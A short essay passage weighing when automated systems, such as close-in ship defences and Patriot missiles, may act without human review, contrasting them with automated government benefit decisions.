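One-sided automation could work in reverse, with software able to block a shot but not fire one. Such a block might have saved the Iranian airliner in 1988. But a system that wrongly holds fire may get people on its own side killed, as at Dhahran, whereas a benefits computer that wrongly grants a payment loses the government money.

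Decisions about a building that will still be there tomorrow can wait in a queue for human review, but a missile seconds from a ship leaves no time for that. Taken literally, the principle that Engin and colleagues propose for government decisions would forbid automatic close-in ship defence, because a death is irreversible and no person is present when the gun selects its target. The objection about who wrote the rules is stronger here. A captain who switches on such a gun in open water, with no friendly aircraft nearby, has a good idea of what it will shoot at. The people who wrote Patriot's broad criteria couldn't have predicted this as well for the crowded sky over Iraq, so deciding in advance there would require much narrower criteria or a person able to check the target.
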